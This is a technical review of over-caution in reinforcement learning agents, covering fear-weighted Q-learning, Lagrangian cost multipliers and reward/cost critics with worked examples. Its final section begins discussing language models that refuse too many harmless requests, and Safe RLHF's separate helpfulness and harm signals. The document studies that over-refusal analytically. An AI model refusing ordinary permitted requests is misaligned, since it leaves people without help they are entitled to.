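Here $\omega$ is the weight on fear, from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent stands beside a painful square on the way to a reward. Going forward has a $Q$ of 0.8, backing away has a $Q$ of 0.6, and the fear value is 0.3.

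| Weight on fear | Score for going forward | Score for backing away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The agent starts to prefer backing away when $\omega$ passes 0.4. The $Q$ for going forward already includes the expected pain, so the fear value counts that pain a second time. A high $\omega$ also shrinks every $Q$, and at 0.9 a reward has a tenth of its normal effect on the agent's choices.

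In the flexible version of the model, $\omega$ depends on recent surprise. The agent keeps a running average, $\Omega$, of the size of its instrumental prediction errors:

$$\Omega \leftarrow (1-\alpha_\Omega\alpha)\,\Omega + \alpha_\Omega\alpha\,|\delta| \qquad \omega = \min(\kappa\,\Omega,\ 1)$$

The number $\alpha_\Omega$ sets how fast the average changes, and $\kappa$ converts it into a weight. The agent is meant to be cautious while its surroundings still surprise it and bolder once they don't. In the main simulation, $\alpha$ was 0.1, $\alpha_\Omega$ was 0.6 and $\kappa$ was 6.5. If $\omega$ starts at zero, an unexpected painful square (an error of 0.1) raises it to about 0.04, while unexpectedly reaching a goal worth 1 raises it to 0.39. Because the rule ignores the sign of the error, reaching the goal makes this agent more cautious than landing on the painful square does.

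Both $V_p$ and $\Omega$ start at zero, so the fear system cannot prevent the first injury. But the agent starts with withdrawal actions that the researchers chose by training beforehand in the same environment, with punishments but no reward, as a stand-in for evolution. The purely instrumental agent had no such preparation, which may explain part of the difference in safety.

### How much fear helped

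In the main test, the agent crossed a grid from one corner to a goal with a reward of 1 in the opposite corner. Some squares on the way inflicted 0.1 pain, and one move in ten slipped sideways. Mahajan and colleagues trained each agent for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured safety by total pain and efficiency by total steps.

With a fixed $\omega$ of 0.1 or 0.5, the agent suffered less pain than one without fear. A weight of 0.5 was the safest of the three fixed weights tested, but it slowed learning. At 0.9 the agent wandered instead of heading for the goal and did badly on both measures. An episode ended only when the agent reached the goal, so wandering gave it more time to get hurt.

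The flexible agent received almost as little pain as the agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight, $\omega$, was high early in training and settled at 0.42. A fixed weight of 0.42 might have done nearly as well, but this comparison included no fixed weights between 0.1 and 0.5.

A different experiment gives better evidence for flexibility. Mahajan and colleagues moved the goal to another corner after 500 episodes. The flexible agent found the new location efficiently, while the agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 kept to its old behaviour. But the danger stayed in the same place, so the experiment does not show whether fear would persist after the danger was removed.

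The flexible weight also has limits. It stayed at 0.42 because the sideways slips kept causing errors that learning could not remove. The two-path example has the same problem. An agent that correctly values the risky path at 6 still has an error of 4 after a trip without a shock and −16 after a trip with one, so the average size of its errors stays at 6.4. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish kinds of uncertainty.

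The settings need tuning too. With $\kappa$ at 6.5, an average error above 0.15 pushes $\omega$ to 1, at which point reward no longer affects the agent's choices. Outcomes ten times as large would probably have this effect. The researchers searched for suitable values of $\alpha_\Omega$ and $\kappa$ in each environment, and they claim only that good settings exist. Nearby settings also worked, and the flexible agent did well in three other environments, including one with a moving predator that could kill it. The best fixed weight was different in each environment, which is a practical reason to use a weight that adjusts itself.

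### How fear hides a reward

Strong fear also changes what an agent learns about reward. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the right arm to a reward of 1, but every route to the larger reward caused at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right arm was only slightly better, and an agent without fear chose the two about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear increased, the agent chose the smaller reward more often, and its estimates for the squares leading to the larger one stayed low.

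Those estimates stay low because Q-learning passes the value of a goal back only one square per visit. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor to a reward of 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no pain or discounting.

| Visits to the goal | Estimate one square away | Two squares away | Three squares away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

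After five visits, the estimate three squares away is still lower than the 0.1 available in the other arm of the maze. An agent that turns back from pain seldom completes a visit, so it chooses at the junction using an estimate it has barely learned. The mistake lost the agent little reward in this maze because the two arms were nearly equal. A larger reward would not have helped much, because even if the goal were worth 10, the estimate three squares away would be only 0.09 after five visits.

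In another maze with three routes, fixed weights up to 0.7 reduced pain, while higher ones could increase both pain and the number of steps. At 0.9 the agent spent much of its time on the longest route, which was free of pain. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that a constant weight this high could model anxious behaviour. The researchers set the weight, but the agent's ignorance of the reward developed through learning.

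Rewards cannot erase the fear memory, but repeated visits without pain can. If the next state is safe, each such visit reduces $V_p$ by 10% at a learning rate of 0.1. A frightened agent rarely makes these visits, so avoidance protects its fear from extinction, as it can in animals.

### Freezing in a painful place

Fear can even increase pain when the automatic response is the wrong one. Mahajan and colleagues built a small grid based on a theory of chronic pain, in which fear of moving stops a patient from discovering that movement would relieve the pain. The agent started in the centre and could stay still or move to a goal at one end, and the episode restarted if it took more than 100 steps. With a constant weight on fear, the agent often failed to reach the goal and remained in pain, while an agent without fear went through the pain and collected the reward.

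This trap can be strong. Suppose staying still brings a pain of 0.1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fear value climbs towards 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, ten times the value of the goal. If staying still is the withdrawal response, even an $\omega$ of 0.1 adds a full point to its score. The fear then keeps the agent in place, where continued pain increases the fear. The flexible agent escaped, as the rule would predict, because constant pain soon stops being surprising and $\omega$ falls.

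### Would a heavier punishment do the same?

Mahajan and colleagues concede that an instrumental learner that is more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly. They prefer the fear system partly because researchers know more about the brain regions involved in fear than about any that control sensitivity to punishment. That is a reason for neuroscientists to use the model, but it doesn't help decide how to build an AI system.

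The two designs can produce similar behavior in the agent beside the painful square. Suppose its $Q$ of 0.8 for going forward is a reward of 1.1 minus an expected pain of 0.3, while backing away is worth 0.6 and involves no pain. A single-signal learner that counts pain twice values going forward at 0.5 and backs away, as the fear-driven agent does when $\omega$ is 0.5. It would also visit the reward less often and so learn its value slowly. Most of the avoidance in the grids and mazes could therefore occur without a separate fear value.

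Freezing is harder to reproduce by making an agent weigh pain more heavily, because staying in a painful place then becomes less attractive. Freezing traps an agent only if predicted harm triggers one fixed response, whatever that response achieves. A punishment learner that evaluates each action separately, as MaxPain does, need not have such a response.

In his doctoral thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, Mahajan (2025) describes the conflict between safety and efficiency as one between control systems of differing complexity. He suggests that combining controllers with similar capabilities might ease the conflict. If so, engineers could keep a separate estimate of harm and leave out the reflex that caused the freezing.

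Risk-averse agents, which focus on their worst outcomes, can make similarly cautious choices without a fear system. Mahajan and colleagues distinguish them from fear-driven agents by the kind of error each can make. A risk-averse agent pursues its goal correctly, though the goal may be wrong, while a fear-driven agent has the right goal but pursues it badly. More experience should therefore help the fear-driven agent, provided its fear fades as it learns.

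### Testing flexible fear in people

The researchers then looked for flexible fear in 28 healthy volunteers. In virtual reality, each person had about two seconds to touch a jellyfish or pull their hand back. The wrong choice usually led to a painful electric shock. There were 240 trials, with jellyfish of four colours.

| Jellyfish | First 120 trials | Last 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| First colour | Touching prevents the shock 80% of the time | The same |
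| Second colour | Withdrawing prevents the shock 80% of the time | The same |
| Third colour | A 50% chance of a shock whatever the person does | Touching prevents the shock 80% of the time |
| Fourth colour | A 50% chance of a shock whatever the person does | Withdrawing prevents the shock 80% of the time |

If fear works as it does in the model, people should sometimes withdraw from jellyfish they ought to touch. They should also be slow to touch and quick to withdraw. These biases should weaken in the second half, when all the shocks become partly controllable.

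Volunteers learned the task, receiving an average of 89 shocks, compared with about 120 for random choices and about 66 for perfect ones. But the direct measures of behaviour did not confirm the predictions. The bias towards withdrawing narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0504), and its expected decline was far from significant (p = 0.76). Neither the bias in reaction times (p = 0.09) nor its decline (p = 0.15) was significant. Overall, people touched the jellyfish more often than they withdrew. Mahajan and colleagues point out that these measures cannot distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random one.

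They then compared four models of the volunteers' choices, using a score that estimates how well each model would predict new data (lower is better).

| Model | Score for choices | Score for choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental learning only | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With a general tendency to touch or withdraw | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| With that tendency and fixed fear | 7,948 | 12,296 |
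| With that tendency and flexible fear | 7,864 | 12,206 |

The general tendency improved the fit the most. Fixed fear added little, and flexible fear improved the fit by a further 84 points for choices alone and 91 points for choices and reaction times together. The evidence for flexible fear depends on this comparison of models.

Other changes over the session could also explain the better fit. In the flexible model, $\omega$ falls with time, which gives $Q$ more weight and makes the predicted choices more consistent, but people may have become more consistent simply through practice. Mahajan and colleagues accept that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less predictable. Their models had no separate setting for sensitivity to punishment, so the comparison does not test the rival explanation they concede. The task also offered no rewards, so nobody had to give anything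 up to stay safe.

If anxiety and chronic pain come from a failure to turn fear down rather than from constantly high fear, treatment should help patients recognise which threats they can control. The study included no patients, so this idea is untested.

### Disorders set by four numbers

The disorders that Lin and colleagues imitate with Split Q-learning depend on four numbers: the weights on new rewards and punishments, $w_+$ and $w_-$, and the shares of the old estimates that the agent retains, $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$. The reward half learns as follows, and the punishment half has the same form:

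$$Q^+(s,a) \leftarrow \lambda_+ Q^+(s,a) + \alpha\left[w_+ r^+ + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^+(s',a') - Q^+(s,a)\right]$$

Their "chronic pain" agent has values of about 0.5 for both reward settings and about 1 for both punishment settings. After 1,000 games of Pac-Man, a video showed it in a corner far from the ghosts, ignoring the food beside it. It stayed there even though every step cost it a point. This looks like excessive avoidance, but the rule almost guarantees it. Lin and colleagues reduce the learning rate with each visit, to $1/n^{0.8}$ on visit $n$, while the agent keeps forgetting half of its reward estimate. For a reward that arrives at once on every visit, the estimates become:

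| Visits | Share of the true reward in the estimate | Share of the true punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 100% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 100% |

After 100 trips on each of the two paths, this agent would value the risky path at 0.24 − 4 = −3.76 and the safe path at 0.10. A single-signal learner that multiplied punishments by about 42 would rank the paths the same way. The avoidance comes from the agent's settings, although having separate halves makes it easy to set the agent to forget rewards and remember punishments. Lin and colleagues say that they use the names of disorders without claiming to capture all aspects of them.

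The same settings can be useful in other tasks. In a card game where the decks with the largest wins also had the largest losses, the "chronic pain" agent scored higher than the other split learners and ordinary Q-learning. But on 100 random problems with two uncertain routes, ordinary Q-learning beat the "chronic pain" agent 85 times and the standard split learner 63 times, although the paper's abstract says the split learners consistently did better.

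*Unified Models of Human Behavioral Agents in Bandits, Contextual Bandits and RL* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2020) applied the same four numbers to simpler agents that choose between options without moving from place to place. In one comparison, the "chronic pain" version beat the standard split learner by 44 to 36. On the problems with two routes, ordinary Q-learning beat the "chronic pain" version by only 48 to 32 in this paper. The settings are therefore not harmful everywhere, and the size of the harm is uncertain.

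Lin and colleagues also ran Pac-Man games in which all the penalties could disappear or return every ten rounds. They could have used these games to test whether avoidance continues after the danger is gone, but they reported only the scores.

### Phobias in a planner

An agent that plans with a map can also avoid too much. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) studied a simulated robot that searches a grid for food and learns extra penalties for places linked to bad experiences. The robot could keep taking long detours around these places even with the whole map visible and a safe route available.

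Suppose the direct route is 10 squares long, a detour is 25 squares long, and each square carries a penalty of 1. If one bad experience adds a penalty of 20 to a square on the direct route, that route totals 30, and the planner takes the detour until the added penalty falls below 15. Seeing the map does not help, because the planner already has all the information about the route. If the added penalty falls only when the robot crosses the square safely, taking the detour also keeps the phobia from fading.

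The robot learns which places to avoid, so its avoidance comes more directly from experience than the behaviour of the "chronic pain" agent does. But a designer still decides how much cost each bad experience adds and how quickly that cost fades. Howard calls a machine distinctly neurotic when it registers its experiences with exaggerated strength. A machine can do this without a separate punishment system, since the planner in the example compares routes by a single total cost.

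Some of Howard's other examples involve no learning. A robot that always moves to the neighbouring square with the least fear can get stuck in a loop. Suppose square A has a fear of 0.1 and its neighbours have 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the robot moves from A to the square with 0.3. If that square's neighbours have 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, the robot goes back to A and repeats these two moves forever. A small penalty for undoing the last move breaks the loop. Howard argues that such repairs can leave larger failures in place, and proposes using evolutionary search to generate test worlds that expose them.

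### A threshold for fear

A system can also come to avoid too many things. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, wanted an agent to avoid fatal mistakes without first making them. Their simulated environment ended an episode without a penalty when the agent took a fatal step. They showed a memory network 38 short sequences of movement towards the danger and 38 of movement elsewhere. When the agent's recent movements resembled the dangerous ones closely enough, the network gave it a negative reward. With a lower threshold for resemblance, more situations counted as dangerous.

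Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which patients may treat harmless features of a situation as signs of danger. The researchers varied the threshold and measured how long episodes lasted, up to a limit of 150 steps.

| Fear signal | Average episode length in steps |
|---|---|
| None | 115 |
| Sequences, low threshold (0.25) | 129 |
| Sequences, middle threshold (0.60) | 135 |
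| Sequences, high threshold (0.95) | 108 |
| Single images instead of sequences | 61 |

The comparison with anxiety is weak. According to the text, the low threshold generally produced the longest episodes, but episodes were longest on average with the middle threshold. None of these agents learned the task. Their average reward for reaching the goal was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy. The agent without fear never reached the goal, so the experiment cannot show that fear made an agent give up a reward it would otherwise have earned.

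The researchers set the threshold by hand, and the agent learned from a single signal because the fear penalty was part of its reward. This had an unexpected effect in the version that used single images, where the fear signal never switched off completely and took about 0.5 off the agent's reward at each step. The agent had almost no chance of reaching the goal, so it did best by ending the episode early, and it went towards the fatal step. At that rate, a full episode of 150 steps would have taken about 73 off its total reward, compared with about 30 for the 61 steps it survived on average.

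## Reward critics and cost critics in safe reinforcement learning

In the robot simulations, researchers chose the penalty for each collision, and in the models of fear they chose how strongly fear affected behaviour. In much of safe reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on cost, a measure of harm, and the algorithm adjusts the weight on cost during training until the agent meets the limit.

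### Maximising reward under a limit

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A constrained Markov decision process, as Li, Kooij and Spaan define it in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), adds a cost at each step, which is never negative, and a limit $d$ on the expected total:

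$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect under the policy $\pi$, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the total cost. The usual way to solve the problem is to combine the two in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the cost multiplier, the weight on cost relative to reward. While the agent looks for a policy that makes $L$ as large as possible, a second rule adjusts the multiplier:

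$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)\right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when cost exceeds the limit and falls when cost is below it, at a speed set by $\eta$. A reward critic learns $Q_r$, a cost critic learns $Q_c$, and the agent favours actions with a high $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$. Because $\lambda$ keeps changing, separate critics are useful, as they let the agent apply each new weight at once. If $\lambda$ were fixed, a single critic trained on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost could learn the same quantity, because values add.

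This design came from optimisation and control theory, not neuroscience. Lagrange multipliers are a standard tool for optimising under constraints, and engineers often treat the multiplier as a controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes training as a closed loop in which a controller measures cost and corrects it. The usual rule for updating the multiplier is a special case of this controller.

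### The two paths with a limit of 2

In the two-path example, the risky path has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 4, and the safe path has a reward of 4 and no cost. An agent that takes the risky path on a share $q$ of its trips has an expected cost of $4q$. If the limit on expected cost is 2, the agent should take the risky path half the time, which gives it an average reward of 7.

The risky path scores $10 - 4\lambda$ and the safe path scores 4, so they are equal when the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1.5. The agent always takes the risky path when $\lambda$ is lower and the safe path when it is higher. At exactly 1.5 it has no preference, and only the limit determines how often it should take each path.

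If the reward on the risky path rose to 1,000, the limit would still allow that path only half the time, but the balancing multiplier would rise to 249. Engineers often cap the multiplier. With a cap of 50, the risky path would score 800, so the agent would take it every time.

A limit on average cost still permits rare disasters. A shock worth −2,000 on one trip in a thousand has an expected cost of 2 per trip, which meets the limit. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) trained 175 agents on tasks with occasional large costs. Eighteen of the agents met the limit on average but exceeded it in the worst of their 20 test episodes.

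### When the multiplier overshoots

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier jumps from zero to the largest permitted value as soon as cost crosses the limit, even when the cost estimates are perfect. Algorithms therefore change the multiplier in small steps, but this can make it respond too late.

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the agent always takes the path with the higher score. If the rule uses up-to-date costs, $\lambda$ climbs to 1.4 and then alternates between 1.6 and 1.4, so the agent keeps switching paths. If the rule instead uses the cost from five rounds earlier, the swings become much larger.

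| Rounds | Multiplier | Path taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Rises from 0 to 1.4 | Risky |
| 8–18 | Rises from 1.6 to 2.6, then falls to 1.6 | Safe |
| 19–29 | Falls from 1.4 to 0.4, then rises to 1.4 | Risky |
| 30–40 | Rises from 1.6 to 2.6, then falls to 1.6 | Safe |

From round 8 onwards the agent takes each path half the time, so its average cost over a full cycle is 2. But the final agent always takes the risky path if training stops in round 25, and never takes it if training stops in round 35. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle in real algorithms, which alternate between breaking the limit and being too conservative.

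One remedy is a PID controller, a standard engineering device that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. It can cause its own kind of overshoot, called wind-up, if the accumulated error keeps growing after the multiplier has reached its cap. Hou and colleagues stop the accumulation at that point. When they removed this safeguard, the average cost in the worst episodes rose in all three tasks, from 0.414 to 0.668 in one, though results varied widely between runs.

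In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They counted an agent as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. Most of the methods build on PPO, a common actor–critic algorithm.

| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks where it was safe | Tasks where it earned the most reward of any safe method |
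|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward | 50% | 1 of 24 |
| PPOLag | Cost multiplier | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| PPOPID | Cost multiplier with a PID controller | 79% | 1 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each change of policy | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows during violations | 71% | 8 of 24 |

The basic multiplier (PPOLag) was the safest method, but it earned the highest reward only twice, both times at the easiest level. Overshoot may not explain its lower rewards elsewhere, since changing one general learning setting raised the reward of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O on a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

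PPOCost, which learns from a single signal, was less safe than PPOLag. This is only weak evidence for using separate critics, because PPOCost's weight on cost was fixed, while PPOLag's adapted to each task.

### Limits that are too tight

Lowering the cost limit does not reliably make an agent safer. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that PPOLag did worse on both reward and safety with a limit of 2 than with a limit of 25.

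A very low limit also slows or prevents the multiplier's fall after it has risen. Since cost is never negative, the multiplier can rise but never fall when the limit is zero. With a limit of 0.01, one round on the risky path raises it by 3.99$\eta$, and the agent needs 399 rounds without cost to undo the increase.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which an agent must reach a target, avoid unsafe areas and keep its running costs low. The tasks used a point robot (PointGoal), an aircraft (FixedWing), a pendulum and two legged robots (Hopper and HalfCheetah), with random noise in their movements. The paper compared its method, RAPCPO, with several others. RESPO limits the expected cost, CPPO limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, and Sauté makes the agent track how much of its cost allowance remains.

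The table shows each method's average cost and how often it reached the target safely. The success rates are calculated from the average costs that Pan and colleagues report for successful trips, failed trips and all trips. For RAPCPO, the calculated rates are within four percentage points of the published ones.

| Task | RAPCPO | RESPO | CPPO | Sauté |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 62, 79% | 133, 80% | 97, 45% | 74, 39% |
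| FixedWing | 37, 89% | 78, 92% | 51, 45% | 44, 36% |
| Hopper | 43, 91% | 73, 95% | 69, 52% | 57, 43% |
| HalfCheetah | 43, 78% | 82, 84% | 57, 37% | 51, 35% |

CPPO and Sauté had lower costs than RESPO but failed about half the time or more. Pan and colleagues explain that these methods often cut costs by staying in "safe but unproductive regions" instead of completing the task.

This resembles excessive avoidance, except that the cost was mostly effort, such as energy use, which the agent incurred at every step. Pan and colleagues also set the other methods' cost limit to the average minimum cost that RAPCPO had achieved, which left little room for a less efficient agent. They note that strict limits work better when only a few dangerous states carry a cost. RAPCPO itself almost stopped moving when they removed its requirement to reach the target, so a weak incentive to finish can have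 the same effect as a strict limit.

### Early harm and too little exploration

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of over-caution that develops through learning. An agent had to cross a small island to a goal without stepping into water, which ended the episode with a penalty. After early failures, it gave low values to every square, including safe ones far from the water. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out.

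This agent learned from a single signal and had no cost critic or multiplier. When Mani and colleagues gave it the distance from each square to the nearest water, it learned which squares were risky. This better information about danger led it to explore more widely, and it reached the goal.

They then built a network that learns this information from the agent's own experience by predicting how many steps away the next harm is likely to be. Adding it to CPO, a standard constrained method, raised the success rate in a driving task from 9% to 47% and lowered the total cost during training from 2,715 to 1,997. In another test, they replaced the network with a prediction of how likely the current policy was to cause harm, which did not help because CPO's cost critic already provided that information.

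Pessimism about cost does not have to stop an agent from exploring. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) found that, in a task where an agent swings up a pole on a cart, more pessimism kept the agent within its cost limit with no significant loss of performance. When the agent had too little optimism about unfamiliar options, it explored too little and failed to extend the area it knew to be safe.

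### Why cost critics underestimate harm

Safe agents can also make the opposite mistake and treat dangerous actions as safe. This is a particular problem for off-policy methods, which learn from stored experience that earlier versions of the policy collected. They need less new data than methods that learn only from the current policy's experience, but their cost critics often underestimate cost.

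*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) explains the cause. An agent that is over its limit looks for the next action with the lowest estimated cost, so its cost critic learns from the target:

$$c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

The lowest estimate is often too low. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 4, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 or 5. The lower of the two is 3 in three cases out of four, so it averages 3.5. With ten actions, it is almost always 3. The critic passes this error back to earlier states, where it can accumulate. An agent with a separate actor has a similar problem, because training steers the actor towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

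The same process makes reward critics too optimistic, but an error in the cost critic is more dangerous. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that a reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly, whereas a cost critic has to get the amount right because the agent compares it with a limit. If the cost critic puts the risky path's cost at 2 instead of 4, an agent that takes the path every time appears to meet the limit while its true cost is twice the estimate. Adjusting the multiplier from observed costs would reveal the violation only after the harm had occurred.

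*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) found such violations in simulated robots that had to stay below a speed limit. An off-policy method with a single cost critic broke the limit on three of the four robots.

### When pessimistic critics overcorrect

A common remedy is to train several cost critics and rely on the more pessimistic estimates. Suppose three critics estimate the cost of the risky path as 2, 4 and 6. An agent that uses the highest estimate will take the path on a third of its trips instead of half, and its average reward will fall from 7 to 6.

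Li, Zanger and colleagues found a larger loss of reward in navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10. Two methods with pessimistic critics, SACLag-UCB and CAL, ended with almost no cost but much less reward than the new method, COP-Q.

Pessimism about cost does not always reduce reward this much. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest of several cost estimates to steer an already trained agent away from actions likely to exceed its remaining cost allowance. In four of five benchmarks, reward rose and cost stayed the same or fell. In the fifth, both fell.

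### COX-Q

Li, Kooij and Spaan's method, COX-Q, changes both the cost critics and the way the agent explores. Each critic predicts a range of possible costs instead of one average. COX-Q pools these predictions and can discard the lowest ones, which counteracts the underestimation of costs. For example, the predictions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 average 4, but discarding the 0 raises the average to 5.

While the predicted cost is within the limit, the agent explores in whatever direction it predicts will bring more reward. When the predicted cost exceeds the limit, the agent looks for a change that neither raises that cost nor lowers the predicted reward. It also takes smaller exploratory steps when a full step would exceed the limit.

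The most demanding test was simulated driving, where the car had 60 seconds to reach its goal. The table shows the number of collisions and timeouts in 2,000 test runs. ORAC is an earlier method that also explores optimistically, and in this test it used the same kind of critics as COX-Q.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy method with a PID multiplier | 331 collisions, 0 timeouts | 183 collisions, 0 timeouts | 195 collisions, 0 timeouts |
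| SACLag | 194 collisions, 2 timeouts | 33 collisions, 0 timeouts | 55 collisions, 0 timeouts |
| CAL | 186 collisions, 1 timeout | 23 collisions, 1 timeout | 36 collisions, 17 timeouts |
| ORAC | 97 collisions, 887 timeouts | 18 collisions, 12 timeouts | 28 collisions, 86 timeouts |
| COX-Q | 99 collisions, 0 timeouts | 12 collisions, 0 timeouts | 21 collisions, 5 timeouts |

The ORAC car ran out of time in 44% of overtaking runs yet collided about as often as the COX-Q car, so its extra caution did not make it safer. It also had nearly twice as many collisions and off-road accidents during training (3,215 against 1,665). Both methods had a cost limit of 0.01, so the limit alone cannot explain the difference. However, each method had only one training run, and the COX-Q car still collided in 5% of overtaking runs.

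COX-Q's way of exploring mattered less in navigation tasks, where reward and cost rarely conflicted. The main problem was that the critics underestimated harm early in training because it was rare, which led the agent to exceed its cost limit. Discarding the lowest predictions could have slowed learning, so the researchers kept them all and used a pessimistic estimate of cost.

### COP-Q

COP-Q addresses the excess caution that comes from being pessimistic about reward and safety separately. An agent that combines the lowest estimate of reward with the lowest estimate of safety may act on a pair of estimates that no single critic produced. This often happens when reward and safety conflict, because critics that give an action a higher reward estimate tend to give it a lower safety estimate.

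COP-Q lowers the safety estimate first, according to how much the critics disagree about safety. It then lowers the reward estimate by an amount that depends on $\rho$, which now stands for the correlation between the critics' reward and safety estimates. With equal weights on both, that amount is proportional to:

$$\rho + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

This equals 1 when there is no correlation. At a correlation of −0.41, the average for a simulated humanoid robot, it is about 0.50, so COP-Q lowers the reward estimate half as much as it would with no correlation. The safety estimate remains fully pessimistic.

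Li, Zanger and colleagues tested this on four walking robots and counted falls in 1,000 test episodes.

| How the critics were pessimistic | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About reward plus safety as a single total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| About each, with shared critics | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| About each, with separate critics | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

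The improvement was largest for the humanoid, where reward and safety conflicted most, and absent for the ant, where they hardly conflicted. Separate critics also led to fewer falls on every robot than pessimism about a single total, although the difference was small for the humanoid. This is some evidence that a learner should handle uncertainty about safety separately, even if it later adds safety and reward together.

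The "safety" signal in this test also included forward speed. When the researchers used a signal that recorded only whether the robot was upright, COP-Q was no safer than separate critics, and its training became unstable on two robots. This is an important limitation because many serious harms give a similarly sparse signal.

### Which kinds of over-caution resemble anxiety

The causes of over-caution differ in what would end it, and only some of them resemble anxious avoidance.

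| Cause | What would end the over-caution | Resemblance to anxious avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Too little exploration | Returning to the avoided place | Close |
| Overestimated cost | More accurate information about the danger | Close if avoidance prevents correction |
| Multiplier overshoot | Further training with costs below the limit | Weak |
| A limit set too tight | A different limit | Weak |

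The island agent's lack of exploration is another example of the hot stove effect. The agent stopped visiting the places that would have corrected its estimates, just as avoidance can keep an animal's fear from extinguishing. It also assigned low values to safe squares, which resembles fear spreading to harmless situations. The agent had only a single signal, so these effects can arise without separate reward and cost critics.

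Pessimistic cost critics can have the same problem. Their caution comes from disagreement, which more data should reduce, but an agent that avoids a situation never collects data about it. Learned predictions of danger can also become outdated. Mani and colleagues moved their danger-predicting network to a new task with different hazards. When they kept the network fixed, the agent learned faster at first but ended up performing worse than one whose network learned from scratch. Letting the network continue to learn removed this disadvantage in final performance.

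An overshooting multiplier falls when the agent avoids the risky path, because the agent stops incurring costs. In the two-path example, the agent returns to the risky path after 11 rounds. Even if its cost critic wrongly puts that path's cost at 8, the agent eventually returns, once the multiplier drops below 0.75. Fear in animals doesn't guarantee such a return. However, the multiplier helps only while training continues, and with a limit near zero it falls so slowly that the agent may not return in any reasonable time.

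An agent with a tight limit may have accurate estimates and still avoid the risky path because its designer asked it to. In that respect, it is more like the risk-averse agents described earlier than like an anxious person who has misjudged the danger.

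## Separate helpfulness and harm signals in language models

Language models can also become too cautious. Developers train them to be helpful and to avoid causing harm, and a model can avoid harm by refusing too many requests, including harmless ones. This over-refusal may be the counterpart of excessive avoidance. Some training methods use separate signals for helpfulness and harm, so we can ask whether separating them causes over-refusal or reduces it.

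### How Safe RLHF works

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write higher-scoring responses. In the standard method, a single preference covers both helpfulness and harm.

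*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harm. Annotators labelled each response as harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The study trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and the labels.

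Both models treat the difference between two scores as a prediction of how people will rank the responses. For responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, the reward model predicts:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\left(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\right) \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

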